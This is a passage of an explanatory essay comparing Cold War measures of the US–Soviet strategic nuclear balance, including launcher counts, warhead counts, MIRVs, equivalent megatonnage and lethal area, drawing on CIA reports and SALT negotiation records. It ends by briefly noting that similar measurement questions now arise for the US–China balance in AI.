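# Rival measures of the US–Soviet nuclear balance, and of the US–China balance in AI

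## What was being compared

The strategic nuclear balance was a comparison of the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union, made repeatedly through most of the Cold War. By the mid-1970s each country had thousands of nuclear weapons that could reach the other's territory, and American officials, intelligence analysts and outside experts argued over which side was ahead. They disagreed partly about facts they could only estimate, such as the accuracy of Soviet missiles. But much of the disagreement would have remained even with perfect information, because the two forces were so different that the United States led by some measures and trailed by others, and the answer depended on which measures people chose.

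### The weapons

Analysts called a nuclear weapon strategic if it was meant for the other superpower's homeland rather than a battlefield. There were three ways to deliver one. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes off from land, coasts through space and comes down on a target thousands of miles away. By the 1970s most ICBMs stood in silos, which are underground shafts with heavy lids. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) makes a similar flight from a tube in a submarine. A heavy bomber is an aircraft with enough range to reach the other country, and it carries bombs or short-range missiles. Analysts counted each silo, tube and bomber as one strategic nuclear delivery vehicle, or launcher.

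A warhead, or reentry vehicle (RV), is one nuclear weapon that can go to one target. The first ICBMs carried one warhead each, so counting missiles gave the same total as counting warheads. Engineers then learned to put several warheads on one missile. In the simpler design, the warheads all fall in a cluster around one target, and analysts usually still counted the cluster as one. With multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs, the last stage of the missile changes course between releases so that each warhead can have its own target. This made the warhead total differ from the missile total. The United States put its first MIRVed ICBM into service in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in 1974.

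Yield and accuracy describe how much damage a warhead can do. Yield is its explosive energy, measured in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) or megatons (millions of tons). Accuracy is measured by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads should land, so a smaller CEP means greater accuracy. A half-mile miss hardly matters against a city if the yield is large, but it may leave a missile in a silo intact, because a silo can withstand far more blast than a building can.

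### Two forces of different shape

Norris and Cochran, in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989*, reconstructed both arsenals year by year for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. For the end of 1976 their figures are these:

| | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 1,054 | 2,144 | 1,539 | 2,099 |
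| SLBMs | 656 | 4,688 | 849 | 810 |
| Heavy bombers | 382 | 3,850 | 157 | 568 |
| Total | 2,092 | 10,682 | 2,545 | 3,477 |

The Soviet Union had more launchers, but the United States had three times as many warheads. About 60 percent of Soviet warheads were on ICBMs, compared with 20 percent of American warheads. Another 44 percent of American warheads were on submarines, and 36 percent were on bombers.

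The CIA's *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance* (November 1976), a secret report that has since been released, gives the reasons. American planners worried most about a surprise attack. They wanted three separate forces, the "Triad", so that if one failed or the Soviets destroyed it, the others could still retaliate. They kept about half of their missile submarines at sea at any time and a large fraction of their bombers on alert. Soviet planners, as far as the CIA could tell, expected to have warning before a war. They normally had no more than 15 percent of their missile submarines on patrol, and they did not disperse their bombers, which left the bombers vulnerable to a surprise attack.

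The missiles themselves also differed, though the Soviet ones had not always been bigger. The American Titan II of 1963 could deliver roughly twice the yield of any Soviet ICBM until 1966. But the United States expanded its force with the Minuteman, a much smaller, cheaper and more accurate missile that burned solid fuel and could be launched quickly. The Soviet Union built both a missile of about the Minuteman's size, the SS-11, and a far larger one, the SS-9. (These are Western names; the Soviet designation for the SS-9 was R-36.) The CIA did not know why the Soviets wanted so large a missile. It might have been to make up for poor accuracy, to offset the Titan II, or to threaten American silos. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008), a study of the Soviet build-up based on Soviet archives, describes a traditional reliance on relatively large land-based missiles, which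 gave the Soviet Union room for many warheads once it had its own MIRVs.

### Who led on what

In the mid-1960s it was clear which side was ahead. By Norris and Cochran's figures, at the end of 1965 the United States had 1,888 launchers to the Soviet Union's 463, and 4,703 warheads to 829. An article in The New Republic from Robert McNamara's years as Secretary of Defense could sum up American superiority in a single ratio, "approximately 3 or 4 to 1". The CIA recalled that the United States had led by a wide margin in every simple numerical measure. When one side leads on every measure, it also leads under any weighting of launchers, warheads and yield.

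That stopped being true over the next ten years. The Soviet Union passed the United States in ICBMs in 1970 and in SLBM launchers in 1974–75. In *Strategic Forces*, his annual report as Secretary of Defense, Schlesinger (1974) wrote that the Soviets were steadily closing the gap. The United States stayed at 1,710 missile launchers but was pulling ahead in warheads, because MIRVs raised the number on those launchers from 1,700 in 1969 to more than 6,800 in 1976.

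The CIA's report of November 1976 set out the result:

| Measure | What it adds up | Leader in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | ICBM and SLBM launchers and heavy bombers | Soviet Union |
| Equivalent megatonnage | Yields, adjusted because a weapon's area of destruction grows more slowly than its yield | Soviet Union |
| Missile throw-weight | The weight that missiles can deliver toward their targets | Soviet Union |
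| Lethal area | The ground a force could subject to a blast of 15 pounds per square inch, enough to destroy most factories | Soviet Union |
| Missile warheads | Separately targetable warheads on ICBMs and SLBMs | United States |
| Total weapons | Missile warheads plus bomber weapons | United States |
| Missile K factor | A score for silo-killing power that combines yield with accuracy | United States |

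The four-to-three count is a poor summary of the balance because the entries overlap. Equivalent megatonnage, throw-weight and lethal area are all higher for large missiles with powerful warheads, so three of the Soviet leads result largely from one decision about missile size. Two of the American leads are warhead counts, and one count includes the other. An analyst could add more overlapping measures to either column without learning anything new about the forces. The CIA did not try to add up the leads, and concluded only that it had become increasingly difficult to determine which country held an advantage.

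The report left out civil defence, air defence and antisubmarine warfare, though it granted that they affected how people saw the balance. It also left out readiness. Apart from the plain count of delivery vehicles, the CIA's measures covered the "on-line" force, which excludes submarines in shipyard overhaul and silos under conversion. But a Soviet submarine in port still counted for as much as an American one hidden in the Atlantic, even though only the American one was likely to survive a surprise attack.

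Because each side led on some measures, the choice of measure became political. Time's 1970s article *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that Soviet missiles had as much as 120 percent more throw-weight than American ones, while American missiles had almost twice as many warheads. It quoted Paul Doty, a Harvard professor, who remarked that American hawks argued from throw-weight and doves from warheads. Hawks thought the United States was falling behind and should build more, while doves thought it had enough.

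The remark suggests that people picked the number after they had picked the conclusion, but there was also an honest disagreement about which number to use. A warhead count describes how many targets a force can attack today, while throw-weight is closer to a forecast, since a missile that can lift more can carry more warheads later. Someone who worried about the next decade had a reason to prefer throw-weight, whatever their politics.

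Official presentations could report each side's advantages and still emphasise one side's. In *FY77 Defense Budget Perspectives*, a set of charts he issued as Secretary of Defense, Rumsfeld (1976) showed the United States ahead in bombers and warheads and the Soviet Union ahead in throw-weight and megatons. He called the position "rough equivalence", but his charts stressed the trend: Soviet ICBMs had increased from about 225 in 1965 to some 1,600, and Soviet submarine missiles from 29 to more than 700. Rumsfeld concluded from the trends in both conventional and nuclear forces that Congress should raise the defence budget.

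### Static, quasi-dynamic and dynamic measures

The CIA sorted the measures by how much of a war each one is meant to represent. A static measure adds up one property of the weapons across the whole force, such as their number or yield, without accounting for their targets. Static measures are easy to calculate and check, and six of the seven lines in the 1976 list are static.

The exception is lethal area, which the CIA called quasi-dynamic. To calculate a measure of this kind, analysts assume a typical target with one fixed degree of resistance to blast, work out what each weapon would do to it, and add up the results. For lethal area, they assumed a target that fails at 15 pounds per square inch. For a similar index for silos, they assumed 1,000, the strength generally attributed to a Minuteman silo. Because the calculation ignores the real pattern of targets, lethal area counts the same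 ground twice where two explosions would overlap, and it treats warheads reserved for silos as if they would destroy cities. By this measure, the CIA found that either country could devastate more than 29,000 square nautical miles of the other, an area about the size of South Korea.

Dynamic measures simulate an attack. The analyst specifies who strikes first, at which targets and with what warning, and then calculates what is left. The two results that mattered most in Washington were how many American silos would survive a Soviet first strike and how much of the Soviet population and industry an American attack would destroy. These results are much closer to what people wanted to know, but they depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions about weapons effects. The CIA described both but printed no calculations for either, because estimates of accuracy, yield and target strength had changed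 so much since 1965 that no consistent method would cover the period. It also did not think such simulations could predict how a war would end, since they left out operational matters such as the timing of all the parts of an attack.

The boundaries between the classes were a little loose. The CIA defined a static measure as the sum of a single characteristic, yet it classed the K factor, which combines two, as static. Santa Fe Corporation's *Measures and Trends U.S. and U.S.S.R. Strategic Force Effectiveness* (1978), a study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, used only two classes, static and dynamic, and treated combined scores as "aggregate" static measures. It plotted thirteen basic measures, gave the limitations of each, and concluded that no single one was enough to answer every question about the balance. The simplest counts gave little indication of what would happen in an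 attack, and calculating that required assumptions that nobody could test.

### Two sample missiles

Whole arsenals are awkward to reason about, and a pair of missiles shows most of what was at issue. Time compared the SS-9 with the Minuteman III, the MIRVed version of the American missile:

| | SS-9 (Soviet) | Minuteman III (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 1 | 3 |
| Yield of each warhead | 25 megatons | 200 kilotons |
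| Miss distance | half a mile | a quarter of a mile |

Each missile fills one silo. The magazine said that the Soviet Union needed three SS-9s to hit the targets that one Minuteman III could hit, which follows from the number of warheads alone. Other measures use other rows of the table, and readers can calculate any of them for each missile to see which scores higher.

The figures are American estimates from the time, and at least one was probably too high. The half-mile was the best accuracy that the Pentagon thought Soviet missiles could achieve. The Federation of American Scientists' *R-36 / SS-9 SCARP* gives the Western intelligence estimate of the heavy warhead's yield as 18 to 25 megatons, so Time had used the top of the range. The Soviet records that Podvig used, from the papers of the Soviet official Vitalii Kataev, list the largest SS-9 warhead at 20 megatons. According to those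 records, 210 SS-9s carried that warhead in 1974 and another 76 carried smaller ones, none above 8.3 megatons. The corrected yield is a fifth lower than the one in the table, but still a hundred times the yield of one Minuteman III warhead.

The same question now arises about artificial intelligence, where computing power, model performance, talent and deployment are all used to judge whether the United States or China is ahead.

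## Counting launchers and counting warheads

The simplest way to compare the two forces is to count launchers, with each silo, submarine tube and heavy bomber counting as one. The CIA noted that Americans argued publicly over this number twice, during the "missile gap" debate of the early 1960s and in the early 1970s, when the two governments were negotiating limits on it. The governments chose to limit launchers largely because each could check the other's total from space.

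### What counts as a launcher

The unit counted is the silo or the tube, whatever missile is inside. A country can keep spare missiles in a warehouse where nobody else can count them, but a spare is of little use without somewhere to launch it from. Norris and Cochran leave spares out of their tables. They report that Soviet crews had apparently practised reloading some silos after a launch, but they thought this unlikely to happen during a nuclear war.

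A launcher also counts only if its missile has enough range. SALT II, the treaty the two countries signed in 1979, set the minimum for land-based missiles at 5,500 kilometres. According to the treaty text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, this is the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. For submarines, according to the National Academies, the rule was to count every ballistic missile tube on a nuclear-powered boat, plus tubes for modern missiles on any other boat.

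Some weapons were hard to place in these categories. An American intelligence estimate in The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents, puts the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at 1,527 on 1 October 1972. The analysts thought that the Soviets might have intended 120 of them for targets in Europe, but counted them anyway because the missiles could reach the United States. Bombers were harder to place. Norris and Cochran include the American FB-111A, a medium bomber, because American war plans included it, and exclude the Soviet Backfire because they considered its role regional. They also leave out several hundred old B-52s stored in Arizona, which the SALT rules counted. That number is large relative to the Soviet lead in launchers, which was 453 at the end of 1976.

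### What a satellite could see

Satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines but not the warheads. A silo takes a long time to dig, never moves and has a lid at ground level. A missile submarine is built in one of a few shipyards and has a hatch over each launch tube. The warheads sit under a cover at the tip of a missile inside a closed silo.

When the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev met President Gerald Ford near Vladivostok in November 1974, he argued to his own aides that their side could observe silos and missiles but could not tell how many warheads there were. He later told the Americans that MIRV warheads "cannot be counted anyway", according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He also teased them about the netting they had once put over their silos, which Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had told him was there to keep rain off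 the drying cement.

Inspectors could have looked inside, but the Soviet Union would not accept them. In the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States proposed limits on testing and deploying MIRVs, which it considered the easiest activities to verify. The Soviets proposed limits on producing and deploying them, without the inspections needed to check production. A limit on testing would also have suited the United States, which was years ahead of the Soviet Union in developing MIRVs. The round ended without any limit on MIRVs.

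Launchers could be counted only while they stayed in one place. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) recounts that American negotiators wanted to ban mobile land-based missiles because such missiles were hard to verify. They did not get the ban, so they formally declared that the United States would consider deploying them inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

### The two counts from 1965 to 1976

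Norris and Cochran give these totals for the end of each year. Several of their Soviet launcher totals do not match the sums of their columns, so the table uses the sums.

| | US launchers | Soviet launchers | US warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1,888 | 463 | 4,703 | 829 |
| 1967 | 2,268 | 947 | 5,330 | 1,349 |
| 1970 | 2,100 | 1,835 | 5,239 | 2,216 |
| 1972 | 2,167 | 2,207 | 7,873 | 2,573 |
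| 1974 | 2,106 | 2,423 | 9,587 | 2,795 |
| 1976 | 2,092 | 2,545 | 10,682 | 3,477 |

The United States finished building ICBM silos and missile submarines of that generation in 1967. After that, its launcher total fell gradually as the Air Force retired old bombers. The Soviet Union kept building. It had 1,053 ICBMs at the end of 1969, one fewer than the United States, and 1,361 a year later. It passed the United States in total launchers, including bombers, in 1972, and in submarine tubes in 1974, by 679 to 656.

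The Soviet Union overtook the United States in launchers between 1965 and 1976, but the American lead in warheads grew. The Soviet Union added 2,082 launchers and 2,648 warheads over that period, while the United States added only 204 launchers but 5,979 warheads. From 1970 to 1976, the American lead in warheads more than doubled, from about 3,000 to about 7,200, while the American launcher total fell by eight.

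### The unequal ceilings of 1972

President Richard Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first SALT agreement on offensive weapons, the Interim Agreement, on 26 May 1972. It was to last five years. It limited missile launchers and left out bombers and warheads:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| SLBM launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| SLBM launchers, maximum | 710 | 950 |
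| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

A country could exceed its starting level of submarine launchers only by dismantling an older launcher for each new one. The United States had 54 old Titan missiles to trade in, which would have raised its limit from 656 to 710. (The Pentagon's history, the OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, gives 744, which does not fit this arithmetic.) American submarines had 16 tubes each, so in practice the trade would have allowed three more boats with 48 missiles. It could not have raised the US total above the existing 1,710 missile launchers. The Soviet Union likewise had to give up an older launcher for each of the last 210 of its 950 permitted submarine tubes, so it could not have both 1,618 ICBMs and 950 submarine missiles.

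Even so, the agreement allowed the Soviet Union several hundred more launchers than the United States. In its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), the office of Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, expected critics to say that the agreement "ratifies not parity but Soviet superiority", because the Soviets could catch up in MIRVs but the United States could not catch up in missiles. The notes answer this in two ways.

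One answer was that the United States had not given up anything it planned to build. It planned no more land-based missiles, and its next submarine could not be ready before 1978 even if the Navy rushed. The Soviets were building eight or nine missile submarines a year, which would give them 80 to 85 modern boats and more than 1,000 missiles in five years. The ceiling limited them to 62 boats and 950 missiles. This argument depends on a guess about what the Soviets would have built without the ceiling, and even according to the notes, they may not have planned to add more ICBMs.

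The other answer was that launchers were the wrong measure. MIRVs were about to raise the Minuteman force from 1,100 warheads to about 2,100, and the Poseidon, a new submarine missile, carried ten warheads. The agreement did not limit bombers, and the United States had about 450 B-52s against some 190 Soviet heavy bombers. The OSD Historical Office gives much the same justification, and adds that American missiles were more accurate.

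The weakness of this second answer is that the agreement fixed the Soviet lead in missile numbers but not the American leads that were supposed to offset it. The agreement did not stop the Soviet Union from putting MIRVs on its larger number of missiles. Within days of the signing, Senator Henry Jackson, the most influential critic in Congress, complained that it locked in a Soviet advantage in missile payload. The Office of the Historian reproduces part of his statement.

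Norris and Cochran's figures support both Kissinger's office and its critics, but for different periods. The American lead in warheads grew from 5,300 at the end of 1972 to 7,205 at the end of 1976, so the compensation lasted for nearly the agreement's whole term. The Soviets then began to install MIRVs in large numbers, and by the end of 1980 the lead had fallen to about 3,100.

### Equal ceilings at Vladivostok

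Ford and Brezhnev then agreed in principle at Vladivostok to equal limits. Each country would be allowed 2,400 launchers, this time including heavy bombers, and up to 1,320 of its missiles could carry MIRVs. The limits would run to 1985, and each side could choose its own mix of land and sea launchers within them.

The American record shows that the equal limits mainly served domestic politics. Ford arrived with a proposal to allow the Soviet Union 2,400 launchers and the United States 2,200 until the end of 1983, and equal numbers after that. Brezhnev asked about keeping a difference for the whole period, with the Soviets ahead in launchers and the Americans ahead in MIRVs. Kissinger told him that he would personally prefer this on strategic grounds, because the last 200 American launchers "would not be very good systems". To reach 2,400, the United States would have to keep old B-52s and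 Polaris submarines that it could otherwise retire. Ford agreed with Kissinger on the substance but said that he could not persuade Congress and the public to accept unequal totals. (Schlesinger, then Secretary of Defense, had rejected the same trade that summer because he cared about throw-weight.) Brezhnev then proposed equal numbers of both launchers and MIRVs.

He could have objected, as his foreign minister did, that the ceilings were not equal because they left out American aircraft in Europe and the British and French forces. Even leaving those aside, equal ceilings would have allowed very unequal forces. The MIRV limit counted MIRVed missiles regardless of how many warheads each carried, and Kissinger explained that the Americans did not care whether a MIRVed missile had three warheads or 23. Suppose that two countries both build up to the limits and so have the same number of launchers,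 with 1,320 MIRVed missiles and 1,080 others that carry one weapon each. If the first country puts three warheads on each MIRVed missile, it has 5,040 weapons. If the second puts ten on each, it has 14,280.

Ford suggested during the meeting that they might base the agreement on throw-weight instead. Brezhnev replied that they had tried this without success.

In *Vladivostok and Beyond* (1975), the American lawyers Edwin Firmage and David Henry worked out how many ICBM warheads the ceilings would let the Soviet Union deploy. It had 1,410 silo-based ICBMs with one warhead each. They calculated that it could replace 1,320 of these with larger MIRVed missiles and have 6,700 or more warheads by 1985, or about five per new missile. They feared that this would be enough for a credible first strike on American silos. Their warhead estimate was nearly right. Norris and Cochran put Soviet ICBMs at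 1,398 at the end of 1985, with 6,420 warheads. The Soviets had fewer MIRVed missiles than Firmage and Henry had assumed, 818, but more warheads on each, about seven. These totals assume full loads, and Norris and Cochran doubted that every missile carried one. Still, the number of ICBM launchers had hardly changed, while the number of warheads on them had more than quadrupled.

Both leaders had trouble using the launcher as the unit for counting bombers. Brezhnev thought it absurd to count an aircraft with six missiles the same as an aircraft with one. If there were six bottles on the table, he said, "we cannot say we see only one". This is a good argument for counting weapons, but he did not apply it to the ten warheads on a Poseidon missile, perhaps because he had just agreed that nobody could see them.

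### What MIRVs did to the warhead count

The CIA thought the number of warheads had always mattered because it limits how many targets a force can attack. It mattered more in the late 1960s because both countries were considering missile defences, which have to stop each warhead separately. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) notes that American MIRVs threatened the Soviet Union's limited number of defensive missiles.

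Norris and Cochran's tables make it possible to take the American missile total for 1976 apart:

| | Launchers | Warheads on each | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan II | 54 | 1 | 54 |
| Minuteman II | 450 | 1 | 440 |
| Minuteman III | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Polaris | 208 | 1 | 208 |
| Poseidon | 448 | 10 | 4,480 |
| Total | 1,710 | | 6,832 |

(Ten of the Minuteman IIs carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead, to broadcast launch orders during a war.) The growth since 1969 came from putting new missiles into existing silos and tubes. The Poseidon filled about a quarter of the launchers and supplied two thirds of the warheads. The Soviet Union had just begun the same conversion. By the same tables, it had 120 MIRVed missiles at the end of 1976, while the United States had 998.

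### The assumptions inside a warhead count

Launcher totals came largely from photographs. Warhead totals came from multiplying those launchers by a load that somebody had to assume. The CIA used these loads in its 1976 report:

| Launcher | Weapons the CIA counted |
|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 3 |
| Poseidon | 10 |
| Any missile with a cluster that shares one target | 1 |
| B-52 (US) | 4 bombs, or 4 bombs and 6 short-range missiles |
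| Bear (Soviet bomber) | 1 missile or 3 bombs |
| Bison (Soviet bomber) | 2 bombs |

The figure of ten warheads per Poseidon missile was probably a little high. Norris and Cochran cite Senate testimony by Paul Nitze, a former SALT negotiator, which suggests that the average load at the time was nine, although the Navy had tested the missile with as many as 14. Counting one fewer warhead on each of the 448 missiles lowers the American total by about 450, which is a small correction but equals the number of Minuteman II missiles in the American force.

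The Soviets made similar guesses about American missiles. At Vladivostok, by Kissinger's account, they assumed the MIRVed ones carried 12 warheads each, which he called true in theory but not in practice. Brezhnev complained that once the Americans had detected one Soviet missile with three warheads, they assumed all of them had three. He also pointed out that extra warheads add weight and so reduce range, which is why a missile may carry fewer than it can hold. Later treaties avoided some of this guesswork by setting the number of warheads to count for each type of missile.

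The rule for counting clusters made a bigger difference than the Poseidon load. Most American submarine missiles in 1970 were Polaris A-3s, which dropped up to three warheads around one target. American submarines had 656 warheads that year if each cluster counts as one weapon, and 1,552 if the warheads are counted separately. The lower number is better for measuring how many targets the submarines could attack, since a cluster cannot attack two places. Norris and Cochran recommend the higher one for estimating how many warheads a country has manufactured.

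Each bomber counted as one launcher, but bombers were the least certain part of the warhead total. The CIA credited a B-52 with either four or ten weapons. Kissinger's office wrote in 1972 that one could carry up to 20 short-range missiles. Norris and Cochran estimate that the bombers on alert, about 30 percent of the American force, carried an average of 22 weapons each, because the Air Force wanted to get as many weapons as possible off the ground before an attack arrived.

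Published totals differ mostly for this reason. For the middle of 1976 the Pentagon gave 8,900 American weapons and 3,500 Soviet ones, while Norris and Cochran give 10,682 and 3,477 for the end of that year. They suggest that the Pentagon kept its public figure for bombers low to avoid revealing too much about its war plans. A revision, *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996* (Norris and Cochran, 1997), raised the Soviet total for 1976 to 4,005. With their earlier American figure, this lowers the American advantage from about 3.1 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1. The Pentagon's figures give a ratio of 2.5 to 1. The size of the lead is therefore uncertain by a fifth or so, but the United States is well ahead in all of these counts.

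### Should a bomber's weapons count?

Some analysts thought bomber weapons should count for less than missile warheads, or not at all. The CIA gave two reasons. Bombers are less effective against silos and other targets that an attacker has to hit quickly, because they take hours to arrive and a silo may be empty by then. A bomber's weapons also travel together for most of the way, so a defender who shoots down the aircraft destroys them all.

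The first reason holds for attacks on silos but not on most other targets, since a factory or a naval base will still be there after several hours. The second reason is weaker for a B-52 with short-range missiles, which it can release before reaching the target. The second reason also applies to missiles, since a Minuteman III in its silo has all three warheads in one place and a submarine with 16 Poseidons has 160. The OSD Historical Office notes that MIRVs in general concentrate destructive power in fewer vehicles, which rewards whoever strikes first. Someone worried about a surprise attack therefore has a reason to keep counting launchers as well as warheads, because the attacker has to hit the silos.

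The United States was still ahead in 1976 if bombers are left out, with 6,832 warheads to the Soviet Union's 2,909 in Norris and Cochran's original tables, or 2.3 to 1. But its lead looks less secure, because more than a third of American weapons were on bombers and the Soviet bomber force was small.

### The sample missiles

The SS-9 and the Minuteman III each fill one silo, so they are equal in a count of launchers. In a count of warheads, the Minuteman III leads 3 to 1. One version of the SS-9 carried three smaller warheads, but these could not go to separate targets, so under the CIA's rule they count as one and the ratio is still 3 to 1.

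The warhead comparison changed when the Soviet Union replaced the SS-9 with the SS-18. Norris and Cochran list the first MIRVed SS-18 with up to eight warheads and a later version with up to ten. A Minuteman III and the later SS-18 still count as one launcher each, but the Minuteman III carries three warheads and the SS-18 up to ten.

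## Megatonnage and equivalent megatonnage

A count of warheads treats a 25-megaton warhead and a 200-kiloton one as equal, though the first has 125 times the yield. The obvious way to account for that difference is to add up the yields of all the weapons in a force, which gives the force's megatonnage.

According to the CIA, analysts began to use this number because most of the older missiles lacked the accuracy and yield to destroy hardened targets such as silos. Analysts could therefore judge them only by what they would do to large, unprotected targets, above all cities. A miss matters little against a city, so they could ignore accuracy and look only at yield.

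In the early 1960s bombers carried most of the American yield. According to Time's *Defense*, an article from those years, the bomber force had 2,000 bombs of 10 megatons and about 1,600 of 24 megatons. These total more than 58,000 megatons, two thirds of it from the 24-megaton bombs. A sum of yields depends mostly on the few largest types of weapon, which is a problem if those weapons do less damage per megaton than small ones.

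Time reported that the United States had already chosen to rely on hundreds of relatively small weapons instead of a few huge ones, partly because damage does not rise in proportion to megatonnage. McNamara also thought very powerful warheads were worse for retaliation, because they were harder and more expensive to protect from a first strike.

### From volume to area

The blast from an explosion in the air spreads in every direction through a volume, while the city it hits covers only a surface. Leitenberg (1985) points out in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* that the energy going up into the sky or down into the earth does nothing to the buildings on either side.

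The Santa Fe Corporation turned this into a formula in three steps:

1. Choose some strength of blast, for example enough to knock down a brick building. The volume in which the blast is at least that strong is proportional to the yield, Y.
2. The volume of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius. The radius of destruction is therefore proportional to the cube root of the yield, Y^(1/3).
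3. The area of destruction on the ground is proportional to the square of that radius, which makes it proportional to Y^(2/3).

A weapon with eight times the yield of another has twice the radius of destruction and destroys four times the area. Eight of the smaller weapons have the same total yield as the larger one, but they can destroy eight times the area that one of them does if they are far enough apart.

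Equivalent megatonnage (EMT) applies this correction. Analysts score each weapon by its area of destruction relative to that of a one-megaton weapon, then add up the scores.

### A smaller exponent for large warheads

The CIA did not use the 2/3 power for every weapon. With the yield Y in megatons, its rule was:

- below one megaton, EMT = Y^(2/3)
- above one megaton, EMT = Y^(1/2)

Both formulas give 1 for a one-megaton weapon, so the score does not jump where the rule changes.

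The second exponent, 1/2, is a rough discount for the destructive effect that very large weapons waste when used against cities. People and factories are usually concentrated in a dense centre and sparser towards the edges, so once a very large weapon has destroyed the centre, much of its remaining effect falls on suburbs, fields or water.

The 2/3 exponent follows from geometry, but nothing in the physics of blast gives 1/2. The Santa Fe Corporation thought the exponent should vary with the target's size and make-up as well as with the yield. It also thought EMT still overestimated the damage because, except in major cities, the blast from one weapon can easily cover more ground than the whole city does. Leitenberg defines EMT with the 2/3 power at all yields. Two analysts could therefore publish different EMT totals for the same list of weapons.

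### Some worked examples

| Weapons | Raw megatons | EMT by the CIA's rule | EMT with the 2/3 power throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warhead of 1 megaton | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten warheads of 100 kilotons | 1 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| Minuteman III, three warheads of 200 kilotons | 0.6 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| SS-9, one warhead of 25 megatons | 25 | 5 | 8.5 |
| SS-9 with six warheads of 3 megatons | 18 | 10.4 | 12.5 |

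The first two rows have the same total yield, but the ten small warheads have more than twice the equivalent megatonnage of the single large one.

The SS-9 leads the other sample missile by about 42 to 1 in raw megatons but only about 5 to 1 in EMT. If its warhead was 20 megatons, as the Soviet records indicate, the ratios fall to 33 to 1 and a little over 4 to 1.

The last row shows a missile that the Soviet Union never deployed. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* assumed it in working out the worst threat that the United States should prepare for in the early 1970s. The missile has 7 megatons less yield than the single-warhead SS-9 but twice the EMT. MIRVs could thus reduce a force's megatonnage while increasing the area it could destroy.

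The choice of exponent matters much more for the Soviet total than for the American missiles in the table, because it affects only warheads above one megaton. The 210 SS-9s that carried the 20-megaton warhead in 1974 come to 4,200 raw megatons. By the CIA's rule they score about 940 EMT, but with the 2/3 power throughout they score about 1,550. The 550 Minuteman IIIs score about 560 either way. The SS-9s therefore lead by less than 2 to 1 or by nearly 3 to 1, depending on a convention about how much of a large explosion misses the city. (Analysts now face a similar choice when they convert a mixed stock of AI chips into one unit.)

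The CIA's rule also reduces the total for the old American bombs, from the 58,000 megatons in Time's article to about 14,000 EMT. Even that looks high, since the CIA's chart of EMT, which starts in 1965, stays below 7,000 for both countries. Either the Air Force had retired much of this stock by 1965, or the magazine had counted more bombs than the aircraft would have carried.

### When the lead changed

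Two weeks before the SALT talks opened in 1969, Time's *Arms Control* reported that the Soviet Union had an "enormous lead in deliverable megatonnage", but said the value of this lead was debatable. According to the CIA, the Soviet Union overcame the American advantage in equivalent megatonnage (EMT) by the early 1970s. The two reports are compatible, since a force with very large warheads should take the lead in raw megatons before it leads in EMT.

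The Soviet total grew as the SS-9 and other large missiles entered service, while the United States retired its most powerful weapons. Norris, Arkin and Cochran (1987), in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*, count 1,055 American strategic bombers at the end of 1963 and 382 at the end of 1976. The new American missiles carried many small warheads. By these measures the United States was falling behind in the years when its lead in warheads grew fastest.

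The size of the Soviet lead depends on what analysts assumed about bombers. In the Santa Fe Corporation's figures, bombers made up the largest share of American megatonnage until about 1975. But a bomber could carry many different bombs, and the study assumed one megaton for each bomber weapon on both sides. It warned that such assumptions could cause large errors.

Leaving bombers out is worse. Leitenberg found that the 1976–77 edition of *The Military Balance*, a widely trusted annual from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, had omitted American bombers from its EMT table because their loads varied so much. By his account, they carried about half the yield the United States could deliver. He was surely right to argue that even the lowest plausible load would have been a better estimate than zero, since the table was supposed to compare the two forces.

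### Lethal area

Lethal area measures nearly the same thing in square miles. It is the area of ground that a force could subject to a blast of at least 15 pounds per square inch. The Santa Fe Corporation assumed that each weapon would explode at the best height for blast. It expected that pressure to have at least a 90 percent chance of severely damaging wooden, brick and reinforced concrete buildings.

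The Santa Fe study called the 15-pound threshold arbitrary, but lowering it would hardly change the ratio between the two countries' totals, because every weapon's area would increase by about the same proportion.

The bigger difference from EMT is that lethal area scales with the 2/3 power of yield even for large weapons, so a 25-megaton warhead counts for about 8.5 times as much as a one-megaton warhead, compared with 5 times under EMT. This favoured the Soviet Union, which began to pass the United States on this measure in 1970. The CIA attributed the American decline mainly to the retirement of older bombers.

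Submarine missiles show how far this measure can differ from a warhead count. The Santa Fe Corporation estimated that the Soviet Union took the lead in the lethal area of submarine missiles in about 1974. Two years later, American submarines still had more than five times as many warheads. The corporation noted that smaller, more numerous warheads might be the better choice if the other side had dispersed its population and industry.

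EMT, like lethal area, counts ground twice where explosions overlap. The error is largest where an attacker would concentrate its warheads. The Santa Fe Corporation expected that an attack on a large city would require more than one American submarine missile. Warheads that arrive close together can also damage one another. Lethal area ignores the irregular shape of real cities, so part of each blast circle covers empty ground.

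### Small warheads and American cities

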